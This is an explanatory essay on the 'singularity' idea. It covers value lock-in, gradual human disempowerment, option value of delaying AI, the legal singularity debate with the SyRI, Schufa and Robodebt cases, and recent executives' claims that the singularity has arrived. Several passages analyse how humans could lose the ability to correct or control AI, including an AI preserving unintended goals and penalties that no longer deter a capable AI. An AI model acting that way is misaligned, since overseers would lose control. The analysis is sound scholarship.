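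Their argument relies on the ability to copy digital information exactly. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of the AI that interprets its founding values, and each has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in any year. If the failures are independent and the institution replaces damaged copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10^20. Over a trillion years, the chance is about one in 100 million. An AI could also apply the founders' intentions to new situations, and the institution could restart it from a stored copy if its judgement drifted.

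The calculation fails if one fault affects every copy. Lock-in of this kind also requires, at least, that engineers can make an AI pursue the chosen values reliably and that the institution is strong enough to defeat any rival or rebellion. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that this could happen if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself.

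In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it cools. He is especially worried about values that now seem right but would later turn out to be wrong. For most of history, people widely accepted slavery. If a powerful government had been able to fix its values permanently in the eighteenth century, abolition might never have happened.

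These arguments do much more to show that lock-in is possible than that it is likely. Competing powers might keep one another from making any arrangement permanent. A government that could make its values permanent could still leave room to revise them, as most constitutions do. And if engineers can't make an AI keep the goals they choose, a plan to use AI to preserve human values will fail. Lock-in could still happen, because an AI with unintended goals might preserve those instead.

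### Losing influence without a jump

Lock-in by a dominant institution suggests that somebody takes power at a particular moment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence without such a moment, even if AI improved only gradually and no AI system plotted to take control.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, cultures and governments mostly serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs a security force, and its members might refuse to shoot. Voting and boycotts also give people influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think that being needed may matter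 more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

If AI does most of the work, companies and governments will depend less on people. Companies that keep human workers would lose business to those that replace them, and governments would face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that lives on taxes from AI companies to an oil state, which can ignore its citizens because it does not depend on their taxes. Culture could change too, as machines produce more of what people read and watch. Harmful ideologies have been limited by their need for living followers, a limit that would not apply to ideas spread by machines.

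Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Citizens then have money, but they depend on the government more than the government depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

People's loss of influence to AI could be hard to reverse. A strike works because an employer needs workers, and a revolt can succeed because soldiers may change sides. If AI takes over both jobs, people lose these ways of regaining influence at the same time as the influence itself. They might also notice the loss late. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early part of automation and collapse before machines can do every task.

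If the argument is right, the transition would not have to be sudden to be irreversible. Each year could look much like the one before, with no date on which control passed to machines.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) makes a related argument with a formal model. Laws can protect people by penalizing an AI for conflict, but only while the penalty is large compared with what the AI can produce. A penalty of 100 units would strongly deter a system that produces 200 units a year but barely deter one that produces a million. Once people can no longer impose a large enough penalty, the law must be enforced by another AI that cares about humans or by a constraint inside the first one. The danger is smaller in one version of the model, where human productivity rises as fast as the AI's capability.

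### Would everyone lose influence, and would they let it happen?

Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly accept that workers could lose power but doubt that everyone would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, points out that someone would still own the machines. If AI does all the work and people own all the AI, all income goes to people even though nobody earns a wage. The owners would decide what the economy produces, and as its main customers they could also shape culture.

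The notes also raise the question of how the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would lose control if their AI systems told them the truth. There would be few of these leaders, they would deal with one another repeatedly, and they would have strong reasons to cooperate. The notes include a guess that scenarios in which AI is aligned but everyone is still disempowered are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

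This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose influence, but a weaker reason to think the change would be reversible. If a few hundred people controlled machines that did all the work and all the policing, everyone else would have lost the same means of reversing the change, and the concentration of power might be just as permanent for them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers the claim of irreversibility more directly, arguing that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. That is a good reason to expect some correction, but the time helps only if people act before they lose their leverage. They might fail to, the notes add, because with about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs, people who handed more control to AI would do better than those who held back, and many would prefer AI that played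 down the danger. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* is more pessimistic. It treats this failure as the default even if each AI faithfully serves its user and developer, because people would voluntarily hand over more and more power.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that would slow it, such as protest, political conflict and regulation. He also doubts that the change would be global, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions. A country that kept people in charge could serve as an example for others, though Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to fall behind.

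Resistance to new technology has had mixed results. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička concedes that the direct effects were often short-lived. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on the use of AI. Their success supports Jedlička's claim that people can resist, but they succeeded because the studios still needed them. As Kulveit and colleagues would expect, people have to resist while their work is still valuable.

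### When is it worth waiting?

If a decision might be irreversible, that is a reason to delay it, even when going ahead looks better on average. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of developing a natural area.

Suppose a town can dam a valley now or wait ten years. Compared with leaving the valley alone, the dam brings a net benefit of 10 million pounds in the first decade. In the second decade, it brings either a benefit of 60 million or a loss of 50 million, with equal probability. The town will know which by the start of that decade.

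If the town builds now, it can expect 10 + 30 − 25 = 15 million. If it waits, it loses the first 10 million, but it can choose not to build if the news is bad, which gives an expected benefit of 30 million.

| Choice | Expected benefit if the dam is permanent | Expected benefit if the town can remove it free of charge |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 15 million | 40 million |
| Wait ten years, then decide | 30 million | 30 million |

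If the dam is permanent, the town should wait. If the town could remove the dam and restore the valley at no cost, it should build now, enjoy the benefits for the first decade and remove the dam if the news is bad. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so uncertainty alone can't be the reason for waiting.

A change that is expensive to undo falls between reversible and irreversible. If removing the dam cost less than 20 million, building now would still be the better choice. Path dependence usually makes going back expensive but possible, so someone who uses Arrow and Fisher's result to argue for caution about AI has to say what would prevent people from going back or make it very expensive. Extinction or a lasting lock-in would meet that requirement, if there is good reason to think that either might happen.

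Waiting is the better choice only if people also learn something in the meantime. If the town would know no more in ten years than it does now, waiting would be worth only 5 million and the town should build at once. With AI, researchers can learn some things only by building and testing systems, so they might learn less from a complete stop than from small experiments that they can shut down.

Delay also has disadvantages. If the dam brought more than 25 million in its first decade, the town should build it immediately despite the risk. About 60 million people die every year, and if advanced AI could prevent even 1 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 600,000 preventable deaths, which are also irreversible. Unlike the town, an AI company has rivals. If it waits, it might learn how to build a system safely but find that a less careful competitor has already built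 one.

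## What happens when the metaphor is applied to law and government?

Vinge expected that people would have to discard their models at the singularity. Some lawyers use the word for nearly the opposite, a future in which prediction becomes almost perfect. In *The Path of the Law* (2016), Alarie, a law professor at the University of Toronto, called this future the "legal singularity". AI would remove practically all uncertainty about the law, so anyone could find out immediately how it applied to them.

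### More data and better inference

Alarie based his prediction on two trends. Deakin and Markou (2020), in *From Rule of Law to Legal Singularity*, quote him as expecting "more data", because people will measure more of what happens in the world, and "better inference", because machines will recognize patterns more accurately. He does not think the legal singularity requires machines with general intelligence.

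Alarie used tax law as his example and expected the change to be gradual. Much of tax law now consists of standards, vague tests that a court applies after the event. He predicted that detailed rules, which people can look up before they act, would replace many of them. The rules would become enormously complex but distribute taxes and benefits precisely. Eventually they would cover every case in every area of law, and the system would stay "(more or less) in positive and normative equilibrium". Roughly, this means the law would stop changing and people would have no good reason to want it to change.

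Alarie describes the finished system as "beyond the complete understanding of any person". People would rely on its answers without following the reasoning, much as a weak chess player relies on Kasparov to win.

He developed the idea with Abdi Aidid in *The Legal Singularity* (2023). Their central term is "functional completeness", which means that "practically any legal question will have an instantaneous and just resolution". The word "just" requires more than speed and accuracy, since an instant and perfect forecast of a biased judge's decision would not be a just resolution.

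In *Techno-Utopianism for Lawyers?*, Alschner (2023) makes a good case for the book. Even in the richest countries, most people can't afford a lawyer, and the law is so complex and ambiguous that even experts struggle with it. He adds that lawyers see the dangers of AI more readily than what it could do for the public. For example, a tenant who receives an eviction notice may move out because she can't find out whether it is valid. A free and reliable answer would help her greatly, even if the rest of the law stayed uncertain. So people could have much of the benefit without a legal singularity.

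### A speed limit for one driver

Aidid and Alarie expect general rules to give way to "microdirectives", which are instructions for one person in one situation. They took the idea from the legal scholars Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett. One of their examples is a speed limit that depends on the driver's experience.

Suppose the law says only that people must drive at a reasonable speed, and a judge decides after a crash whether the driver did so. To turn this standard into a microdirective, somebody has to say what "reasonable" means. It might mean that a driver must be able to stop within the distance she can see. If she can see d metres ahead, takes t seconds to react and then slows down at a metres per second squared, her highest permissible speed, v, satisfies

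vt + v²/(2a) = d

The first term is the distance she covers before she brakes, and the second is the distance she covers while braking. If a is 7 on a dry road and 4 on a wet one, the car could display these limits.

| Conditions | Driver who reacts in 1 second | Driver who reacts in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, clear for 60 metres | 82 km/h | 65 km/h |
| Wet road, clear for 60 metres | 66 km/h | 55 km/h |
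| Wet road, clear for 30 metres | 43 km/h | 34 km/h |

The driver no longer has to guess what a judge will think. But somebody still judged that stopping distance was what mattered and that people with slow reactions, many of them old, should have to drive more slowly. The formula also makes no exception for a father rushing a badly injured child to hospital. A judge could excuse him afterwards, but a programmer would have to think in advance of him and everybody else who might have a good excuse.

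### Can a machine predict a court?

Speed limits are an easy case because cameras and sensors can supply most of the data. Alschner points out that data about the law is often scarce, incomplete or impossible to observe, so AI tends to be worse at predicting court decisions than traffic.

Aidid and Alarie's main evidence that machines can predict courts comes from American tax law. *Engineered Autopoiesis* (Markou, 2026) reports that their models, trained on past cases, predicted how judges would apply the economic substance doctrine with over 90 per cent accuracy. This doctrine lets the tax authority disregard a transaction that has no real point apart from saving tax. Under a 2010 statute, courts consider whether the transaction meaningfully changed the taxpayer's economic position and whether she had a substantial purpose other than tax.

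Judges can disagree about such questions. In 1992 the computer company Compaq bought a large block of Royal Dutch shares and sold them about an hour later, gaining a valuable tax credit. The Tax Court ruled in 1999 that the deal had no economic substance, but an appeal court ruled in 2001 that it did. Both courts considered the same facts, so a model that used those facts to predict the first decision correctly would have been wrong about the second.

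Whether an accuracy of 90 per cent is impressive depends on how often each side wins. The model would be far better than guessing if taxpayers won half of these cases, but only slightly better than always betting on the government if the government won 85 per cent of them.

Any model that learns from published judgments also has the advantage of working from facts described by a judge who has already decided the case. A judge who has decided that a deal was a sham will tend to describe it in a way that makes it look like one. The taxpayer needs her answer before any judge has described the deal, and she may describe it quite differently.

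Alschner's main objection is that Aidid and Alarie promise that the legal singularity will bring "hard" predictability, which is certainty, but machine learning produces only probabilities. That is "soft" predictability, like a good lawyer's best guess at what a court will do. Even at 90 per cent accuracy, a company that asked twenty unrelated questions would have only about a 12 per cent chance of getting all the answers right.

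Alschner is surprised that the book pays so little attention to programs that encode legal rules directly, which can answer with certainty. He admits that encoding the rules is laborious and often impossible because the law is so messy. For now, he expects AI to help more by searching and describing large numbers of judgments, where a human lawyer can catch its mistakes, than by predicting the next one.

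### Do the trends lead to an end state?

Researchers first used machine learning to predict judgments in 1974, and the field has grown rapidly since 2015. Yet very few commercial products offer such predictions, according to COHUBICOL, a computational law research programme led by Mireille Hildebrandt, a critic of Alarie.

Legal prediction will probably improve, but it may never become perfect. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, 6 per cent because it is too crude and 4 per cent because the outcome depends on unrecorded facts or on which judge hears the case. If better methods halve the first kind of error every five years, the total falls to 7 per cent, then 5.5, then 4.75, but never below 4. Nobody could work out that limit from the early improvements alone, just as it is hard to work out the ceiling of an S-curve from its early part.

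The models could also run short of court decisions to learn from. Alarie, of the University of Toronto, says in *The Legal Singularity* that uncertainty about facts and law drives litigation. If he is right, a model that removed this uncertainty would also prevent most lawsuits. Most people would settle their disputes according to its predictions, and courts would issue fewer judgments, most of them in unusual cases. Engineers would then find it harder to check whether the predictions still matched what a court would decide.

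A complete law might not stay in equilibrium either, because people respond to rules. From 1747 an English householder with ten or more windows paid tax on each window, and unusually many houses had exactly nine. These householders knew what the law was. Parliament later extended the tax to houses with eight windows and then to houses with seven. A fully specified tax code would show every taxpayer where the limits were, so certainty could itself give governments a reason to keep changing the law.

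Alarie answers sceptics by saying that they will keep being right until the evidence inevitably proves them wrong. That may turn out to be true, but by this reasoning no failure counts as evidence against him. The only deadline he suggests is the end of the century.

### What does the borrowed word add?

The legal singularity has little in common with the technological one. Alarie predicts gradual transitions rather than a discontinuity, and he expects the law to become more predictable, whereas Vinge expected the future to become less so. Nor does Alarie show that the change would be irreversible, since he gives no reason why a parliament couldn't change a law that had reached equilibrium. The trend he describes levels off, whereas a formula becomes infinite at a mathematical singularity, so "completion" would describe his idea better.

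According to Canadian Lawyer, Alarie says the title of his book with Aidid plays on the technological singularity. Alschner sees a closer connection, since the book discusses brain-machine interfaces for judges and a network of humans, AI systems and AI-assisted humans that might decide millions of cases. But Alschner finds large parts of the book rather conventional, with long lists of tools that courts already use.

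The word "singularity" makes the change sound inevitable, and Alarie has a commercial interest in that impression because he co-founded and runs Blue J, which sells AI tax research to more than 5,000 organizations. That is a reason to want independent tests of the prediction results, though it does not make him wrong.

Alarie's latest book, *Superjustice* (Oxford University Press, 2026), written with Samuel Becher, sounds more modest. It is described as a blueprint for "hybrid human and AI justice". But Alarie still argues that if law becomes computable, institutions built around scarcity, delay and inconsistency will lose their reason to exist.

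### Does the law need some uncertainty?

Deakin and Markou think that uncertainty lets the law adapt. They accept that part of what courts do resembles machine learning. When an appeal court corrects a lower court, it uses an error to improve later decisions, much as engineers use errors to adjust a model. But judges can also break with precedent by stretching an old concept to fit a new situation. Deakin and Markou argue that machine learning cannot do this.

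A British case illustrates their point. Before 1932, people injured by a faulty product could usually sue only if they had bought it themselves. May Donoghue said she had found the remains of a snail in her ginger beer, but a friend had bought the drink. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer like her. A model trained on the earlier cases would probably have predicted that she would lose, and she would have lost if that prediction had been the final ruling.

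The computer scientist Reuben Binns, whom Markou quotes, notes that one new judgment can overrule a hundred old ones, whereas a model that has learned from thousands of examples hardly changes when one more is added. Engineers could relabel the old cases by hand, but they would first have to decide which of them the new judgment affected, and that is the kind of legal interpretation the machine was meant to make unnecessary.

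Markou, who is a party to the dispute, also reports Aidid and Alarie's replies. They complain that Deakin and Markou would let judges experiment with people's "life, liberty or property". That complaint is fair, because Donoghue was too poor to risk paying the other side's costs, and many people in her position must never have sued. Aidid and Alarie also argue that computational law, like ordinary legal reasoning, is built from established rules and established facts. But this does not help with Donoghue's case, because the rule that decided it was not yet established.

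Aidid and Alarie could also argue that parliaments should update the law, so that no one has to sue without knowing whether they will win. That would work for problems that legislators notice, but they learn of some problems only through lawsuits.

Hildebrandt summarises her objection in the title of an essay, *Code-driven Law: Freezing the Future and Scaling the Past*. People can argue about what a legal text means when an unexpected case arises. Code freezes the future because a programmer has to settle the meaning beforehand, as with the father on his way to hospital. A model trained on old decisions scales the past by applying their patterns to far more people. Deakin and Markou quote her warning against mistaking "the mathematical simulation of legal judgment for legal judgment itself".

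"Freezing" is slightly exaggerated, since a software company can change a program overnight, while a statute may take years. The more serious problem is that a driver can't argue with the company about its code the way they can argue with a judge about what the law means. Jennifer Cobbe, a specialist in law and technology, is concerned with the law's ability to examine itself and change. Markou cites her on how hard it is for courts to review choices that designers have built into a system.

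Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, argues that computation misses the subtext of legal reasoning, and sees lawyers as members of a vocation, not just providers of a service. Aidid and Alarie call this view elitist because it treats judges and lawyers as heroes and ordinary people as minor characters. They also cite studies of American lawsuits over whether workers count as employees, which they take to show that human reasoning produces predictable injustices, especially for women and people of colour.

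This evidence undermines any idealized picture of judges, but it is also a problem for Aidid and Alarie, because a model that learns from unjust decisions will tend to repeat them. According to Alschner, Aidid and Alarie accept that people must fix such problems at their source in society because adjusting the data will not solve them. Better prediction alone would therefore not produce the "just" resolutions they promise.

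### Predictability and arbitrary power

Weber (2020), in *Will the 'Legal Singularity' Hollow Out Law's Normative Core?*, concedes that a legal singularity would make the law more efficient but worries that it would weaken the rule of law. He first distinguishes two forms of predictability. In the weak form, people know what the law requires and can plan around it. In the strong form, which he traces to John Locke, the government must also govern by laws that people can understand and challenge, which protects them from arbitrary power.

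He separates the two by imagining a program called Singulatim that answers every legal question correctly but that nobody can inspect. Suppose a shopkeeper learns from it that she will lose her licence on Friday. She has weak predictability because she can plan for Friday. But if nobody can tell her why she will lose it, she can't find out whether the decision is fair or a minister's revenge.

Weber also defends universality, the idea that the law addresses people as members of one community. He fears that a system of personal predictions would treat each person as a collection of data points.

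Aidid and Alarie answer that the predictability their critic defends has never existed, because citizens, jurors and even lawyers struggle to say what the law is. This reply addresses the law's weak predictability, but even if a government has done badly at telling people what the law is, it still owes them reasons for its decisions.

Their answer on universality is better. The law already treats people differently. Higher earners often pay higher tax rates, and courts expect more care from a surgeon than from a passer-by. But anybody can read the tax rates and campaign to change them. If every citizen had her own rules, people would find it much harder to compare their treatment or campaign together.

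### Markou's charge that the programme replaces law

Markou looks for an objection that would hold even if the machines were accurate, transparent and well designed. He starts from the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's description of law as "autopoietic", meaning that it reproduces itself. A judgment has legal force because of earlier statutes and judgments, and later judgments rely on it. Statutes and judgments all sort conduct into legal and illegal, but lawyers and judges keep revising the rules for sorting it by arguing about them.

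Luhmann also distinguished expectations that people revise when events contradict them from expectations that they keep. A forecaster who expects a dry day revises her expectation when it rains, but when someone steals a bicycle, people keep the rule against theft and pursue the thief. Courts can change a rule, but slowly, through hearings, published reasons and appeals. Markou calls the time and effort this takes "structured friction" and considers it part of what law is. Aidid and Alarie mostly treat it as a burden.

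Markou calls the result "engineered autopoiesis". The system would still use the language of rules, facts and reasons, but it would work more like a thermostat, constantly measuring and correcting. Officials' discretion would pass to whoever chose the data, set the thresholds and decided how to handle exceptions, not to a neutral machine, just as it passed to whoever wrote the formula for the speed limit. Once courts and companies had built their work around the system, changing it would also be expensive, and a dispute about what the law should mean would become a decision about buying new software.

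Markou concludes that the legal singularity would replace law instead of perfecting it. He admits that someone could agree with him and still prefer the replacement. The tenant with the eviction notice may not care whether a sociologist would call her quick answer "law", but she would care a great deal if it was wrong and she had no way to prove it. Markou's argument is most persuasive about the loss of this ability to prove an answer wrong, and that part of it does not depend on Luhmann's theory.

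He proposes, among other safeguards, a "right to a second system", which would let a person have an automated decision reviewed by a different body using a different system, because an appeal that runs the same model again is only "a loop". Aidid and Alarie could easily accept this. But two independent systems will sometimes disagree, so the safeguard would bring back some of the uncertainty they want to remove.

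### SyRI, Schufa and Robodebt

Markou mentions three real disputes over automated systems. The systems were nowhere near functional completeness, but the disputes help show whether courts can challenge a system's design and whether people can undo the harm.

The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined benefits, tax, debt and other records from several agencies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Authorities used it in poorer neighbourhoods. Being flagged could lead to an investigation but did not itself stop anyone's benefits, and the government did not automatically inform the people it flagged. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the public could check how it worked. The government did not appeal and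 stopped using SyRI, but this could not undo the earlier intrusions into people's privacy.

Schufa is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked Schufa how it had calculated her score. The company described its method only in general terms, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument and ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. EU law forbids such decisions unless an exception applies. The court did not say whether the woman's score was wrong. Even if a company corrects a wrong score and the lender reconsiders the loan, the borrower may already have lost the home they wanted to buy.

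Both rulings count against Markou's strongest claim, that the legal system can challenge particular decisions but is "structurally unable" to challenge the conditions that produce them. The Dutch judges rejected a whole system because of how it worked. The European judges examined the score that led to the lender's refusal, not only the refusal itself. Markou says that duties to give reasons and allow review slow the change he fears, but these cases suggest that such duties can do much more than slow it.

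Australia's Robodebt scheme supports his argument better. From 2015 the government looked for benefit overpayments by comparing the income recipients had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked details, it assumed that recipients had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year.

Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other half and truthfully reported no income. Her tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year. The scheme averages this to 1,000 dollars a fortnight, so it counts 13,000 dollars as undeclared income from her time on benefits. It bills her, and she has to find old payslips to prove that she does not owe the money.

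Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging had no proper legal basis. From 2017 some members of an appeals tribunal also found debts unlawful, but their decisions were unpublished, and the government neither appealed nor stopped the averaging. The appeals corrected individual results but left the system running, which is what Markou fears.

The government conceded a test case in 2019. In approving a settlement in 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts, a loss that refunds could not reverse.

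Robodebt relied on simple arithmetic rather than machine learning, so it is poor evidence about how accurate an advanced AI would be. But it gave people quick, definite answers, and the government treated those answers as correct for four years.

### From law to government

Other writers have applied similar ideas to government as a whole. In the Japanese government's plan, "Society 5.0" follows hunting, farming, industrial and information societies. Sensors and AI would anticipate people's needs and meet them as they arise, "thereby optimizing the entire social and organizational system". Deakin and Markou note that the plan does not mention law's role, and they think Alarie's legal singularity would plausibly fill the gap.

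They also infer that Society 5.0 assumes artificial general intelligence, because the plan refers to results from AI "exceeding the capabilities of humans". This inference is weak, since chess programs and pocket calculators exceed human capabilities at specific tasks without having general intelligence. Their objection to the plan's language of optimization is stronger. An engineer can optimize a train timetable once someone has decided how much an hour of a passenger's time is worth compared with an hour of a driver's. But people disagree about what a whole society should aim for, and they settle such disagreements through politics.

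The legal scholar John Morison discusses the possible loss of that politics in his essay *Towards a Democratic Singularity?*. In a democratic singularity, governments would infer what people want from data about their behaviour, so they would no longer need to ask. Such a government might learn that a town wanted more buses sooner than it would through an election. But people often change their minds when they hear one another's arguments, so the preferences a government tries to infer may not have formed yet. Elections also let people remove a government, which even an accurate survey of their preferences cannot do. Morison's subtitle mentions both "the Eradication of Politics" and "the Possibility of Resistance", so he evidently does not regard the outcome as settled.

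The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for government in which algorithms make or shape the important decisions. He thinks public decisions are legitimate only if people can understand them and take part in making them. Algorithms might make better decisions than people but make it impossible for people to understand or take part in them. People could then resist such systems and give up the better decisions, or accept them and have to find some way to "stay on the loop", as Deakin and Markou quote him, which Danaher thinks would be difficult. His argument applies if algorithms are useful and hard to understand, even without sudden change or superintelligence.

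Danaher also helped to develop a way of describing legal change without any singularity. Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas and colleagues, including Danaher, set it out in *Artificial intelligence and legal disruption* (2020). AI lets people do something new, and at some point the existing law copes badly with it. One of three things may then follow:

- **Development.** Lawmakers or judges adapt the law. In 2024, for instance, Britain passed an act that can make a company, instead of the person in the driver's seat, answer for how a self-driving car behaves.
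- **Displacement.** Technology takes over the law's job. If cars could not exceed the speed limit, the police would have no speeding fines to issue.
- **Destruction.** A rule or a legal institution stops working, for example because nobody can enforce it any more.

In the disruption model, different areas of law can follow different paths at different speeds, so the model has no end state or date. It fits the three court disputes well enough. SyRI and Robodebt displaced part of the work of officials, and in the Schufa case judges developed the law in response. But the model is mainly a classification. Unlike Alarie's prediction, which could turn out to be wrong, it could describe both a future in which lawyers hardly notice AI and one in which machines decide every case.

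## How could anyone tell that the singularity has begun?

Most predictions of a technological singularity place it in the future. Since 2025, however, several leaders of AI companies have said that it has started or is about to, and people should be able to check a claim about the present. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes the two earliest statements below, and Shivam's *AI singularity explained* gives those from May and July 2026. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports Clark's statement, from a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank. The last statement is in El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

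| Date | Speaker | Words | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2025 | Elon Musk (Tesla, SpaceX) | "on the event horizon of the singularity" | The point of no return is here or very close |
| June 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI) | "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | The world has crossed it |
| 20 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | "in the foothills of the singularity" | The approach has begun, but not the event |
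| 22 July 2026 | Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | AI has done things people thought it could not |
| 25 July 2026 | Altman | "now, like, in the singularity" | Rapid but gradual change is under way |
| October 2026 | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | "The singularity is here" | AI has begun to speed up research |
| 22 November 2026 | Musk | "Welcome to the singularity" | Superintelligence has arrived |

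The speakers have different evidence in mind. Musk's July post followed a list of recent feats, including the break-in at Hugging Face and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. In November he was reacting to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher who said he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), mathematicians were still checking the proof a day after Musk's post.

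Clark described a loop in which AI helps people make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology, and better technology allows better AI. He said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun", but this is partly a forecast, because he expects science as a whole to speed up "in the coming years".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in March that AI had effectively reached human-level general intelligence. Yet he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*

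### Altman's singularity without a break

Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, was more careful than his remark about the event horizon suggests. Shivam quotes his description of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which Altman distinguished from an AI that updates its own code completely autonomously. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said in the July 2026 podcast that people were now in the moment he used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

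He also said that everything was growing exponentially and that no single moment felt like a tipping point, according to a Chinese account of the interview, 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！AGI加速窗口已至* (2026). Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) likewise describes him as expecting gradual change rather than one dramatic breakthrough.

Altman's description of the singularity as exponential growth leaves out the discontinuity that Ulam and Vinge meant by the word. An exponential curve has no point where it suddenly turns upward, so nobody can use it to tell when the singularity began. By the same reasoning, someone tracking the price of computing could have said in 1975 that the singularity had begun.

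Altman could reply that a smooth curve can still cross an important threshold. ABC News takes him to mean the point at which AI can improve itself. He would then need to say how much self-improvement is enough, since in 2025 he claimed only a "larval" form of it. "Past the event horizon" also implies that people can't go back, which a growth rate can't show.

### What the critics reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complains that none of the executives "has actually defined what they mean". He takes the singularity to be a step beyond AI that can do anything a human expert can. He calls the idea that AI has passed this point "laughable" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up ten tasks to test for human-level AI, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and drafting a persuasive legal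 brief without inventing any cases. People can check the results, but the tasks mostly test breadth, and an AI that wrote poor screenplays might still be able to design its own successor.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concluded from Altman's own timetable that Altman does not believe AI has reached the threshold. Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell's reply is fair if the singularity requires AI to do much of the research, as Good and Vinge assumed.

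Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, doubt that there is a single threshold. They argue that humans and machines can't be ranked on one scale, because AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is "hopeless at others any child can do". The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave Musk a similar answer in November, noting that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours but no car can yet drive itself in all conditions. These are good reasons to distrust a general statement that AI is now smarter than people, but they are weaker objections to an intelligence explosion. As Chalmers pointed out, one ability might be enough to cause an explosion if it helps to build systems with more of that ability.

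Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician, looks at the supposed mechanism. He agrees that some systems already improve parts of themselves:

- AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself.
- The Darwin Gödel Machine modifies its own programming software and tests the results, and some changes make it better at making further changes.
- AlphaEvolve proposes improvements to algorithms, including some that engineers use to train its underlying language model.

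But people set the goals and built the framework in each case. Klainerman argues that these systems "do not come close" to demonstrating a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He compares the problem to making a living cell from simple chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the components, but a reaction that works alone may fail when they add other compounds.

The comparison is a useful warning that success with the parts does not guarantee success with the whole. It is less persuasive as a reason to expect slow progress, because AI companies don't need a loop that runs without people. Researchers and AI systems could speed each other up for years before anyone built a fully autonomous loop. Klainerman also expects that major improvements requiring new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future, but later events could contradict this forecast.

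### Does Bostrom's black hole make the claim untestable?

Bostrom told Business Insider that entering the singularity may be like falling into a black hole. A traveller will "glide over the hole's event horizon" and be cut off from the rest of the universe forever, though to her "everything still seems the same as before".

If he is right, critics cannot refute Altman by pointing out that life looks normal. But the fact that life looks normal doesn't support Altman's claim either. If the world looks the same before and after the singularity begins, nobody can tell from how it looks whether it has begun.

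The claim that AI has passed a point of no return is still partly testable. One successful attempt to turn back would refute it, but a failed attempt would support it only if people had really tried. Similarly, a traveller near a black hole who fires her engines and escapes had not crossed the event horizon, but if she fails to escape, her engines may have been too weak.

Bostrom suggested checking for continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. He sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement because today's systems lack this ability, and he compares them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Engineers can test for continual learning by checking whether a system uses in March what it learned in January.

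The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will identify the singularity only in hindsight. He warns that every point on an exponential curve looks critical to the people living through it. It is therefore better to look for signs that do not depend on how the moment feels.

### A sign for each claim

"Rapid progress is not itself the singularity," as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put it. Each of the four claims needs its own evidence.

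| Claim | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Progress on a consistent measure keeps getting faster for several years | High scores or frequent new releases |
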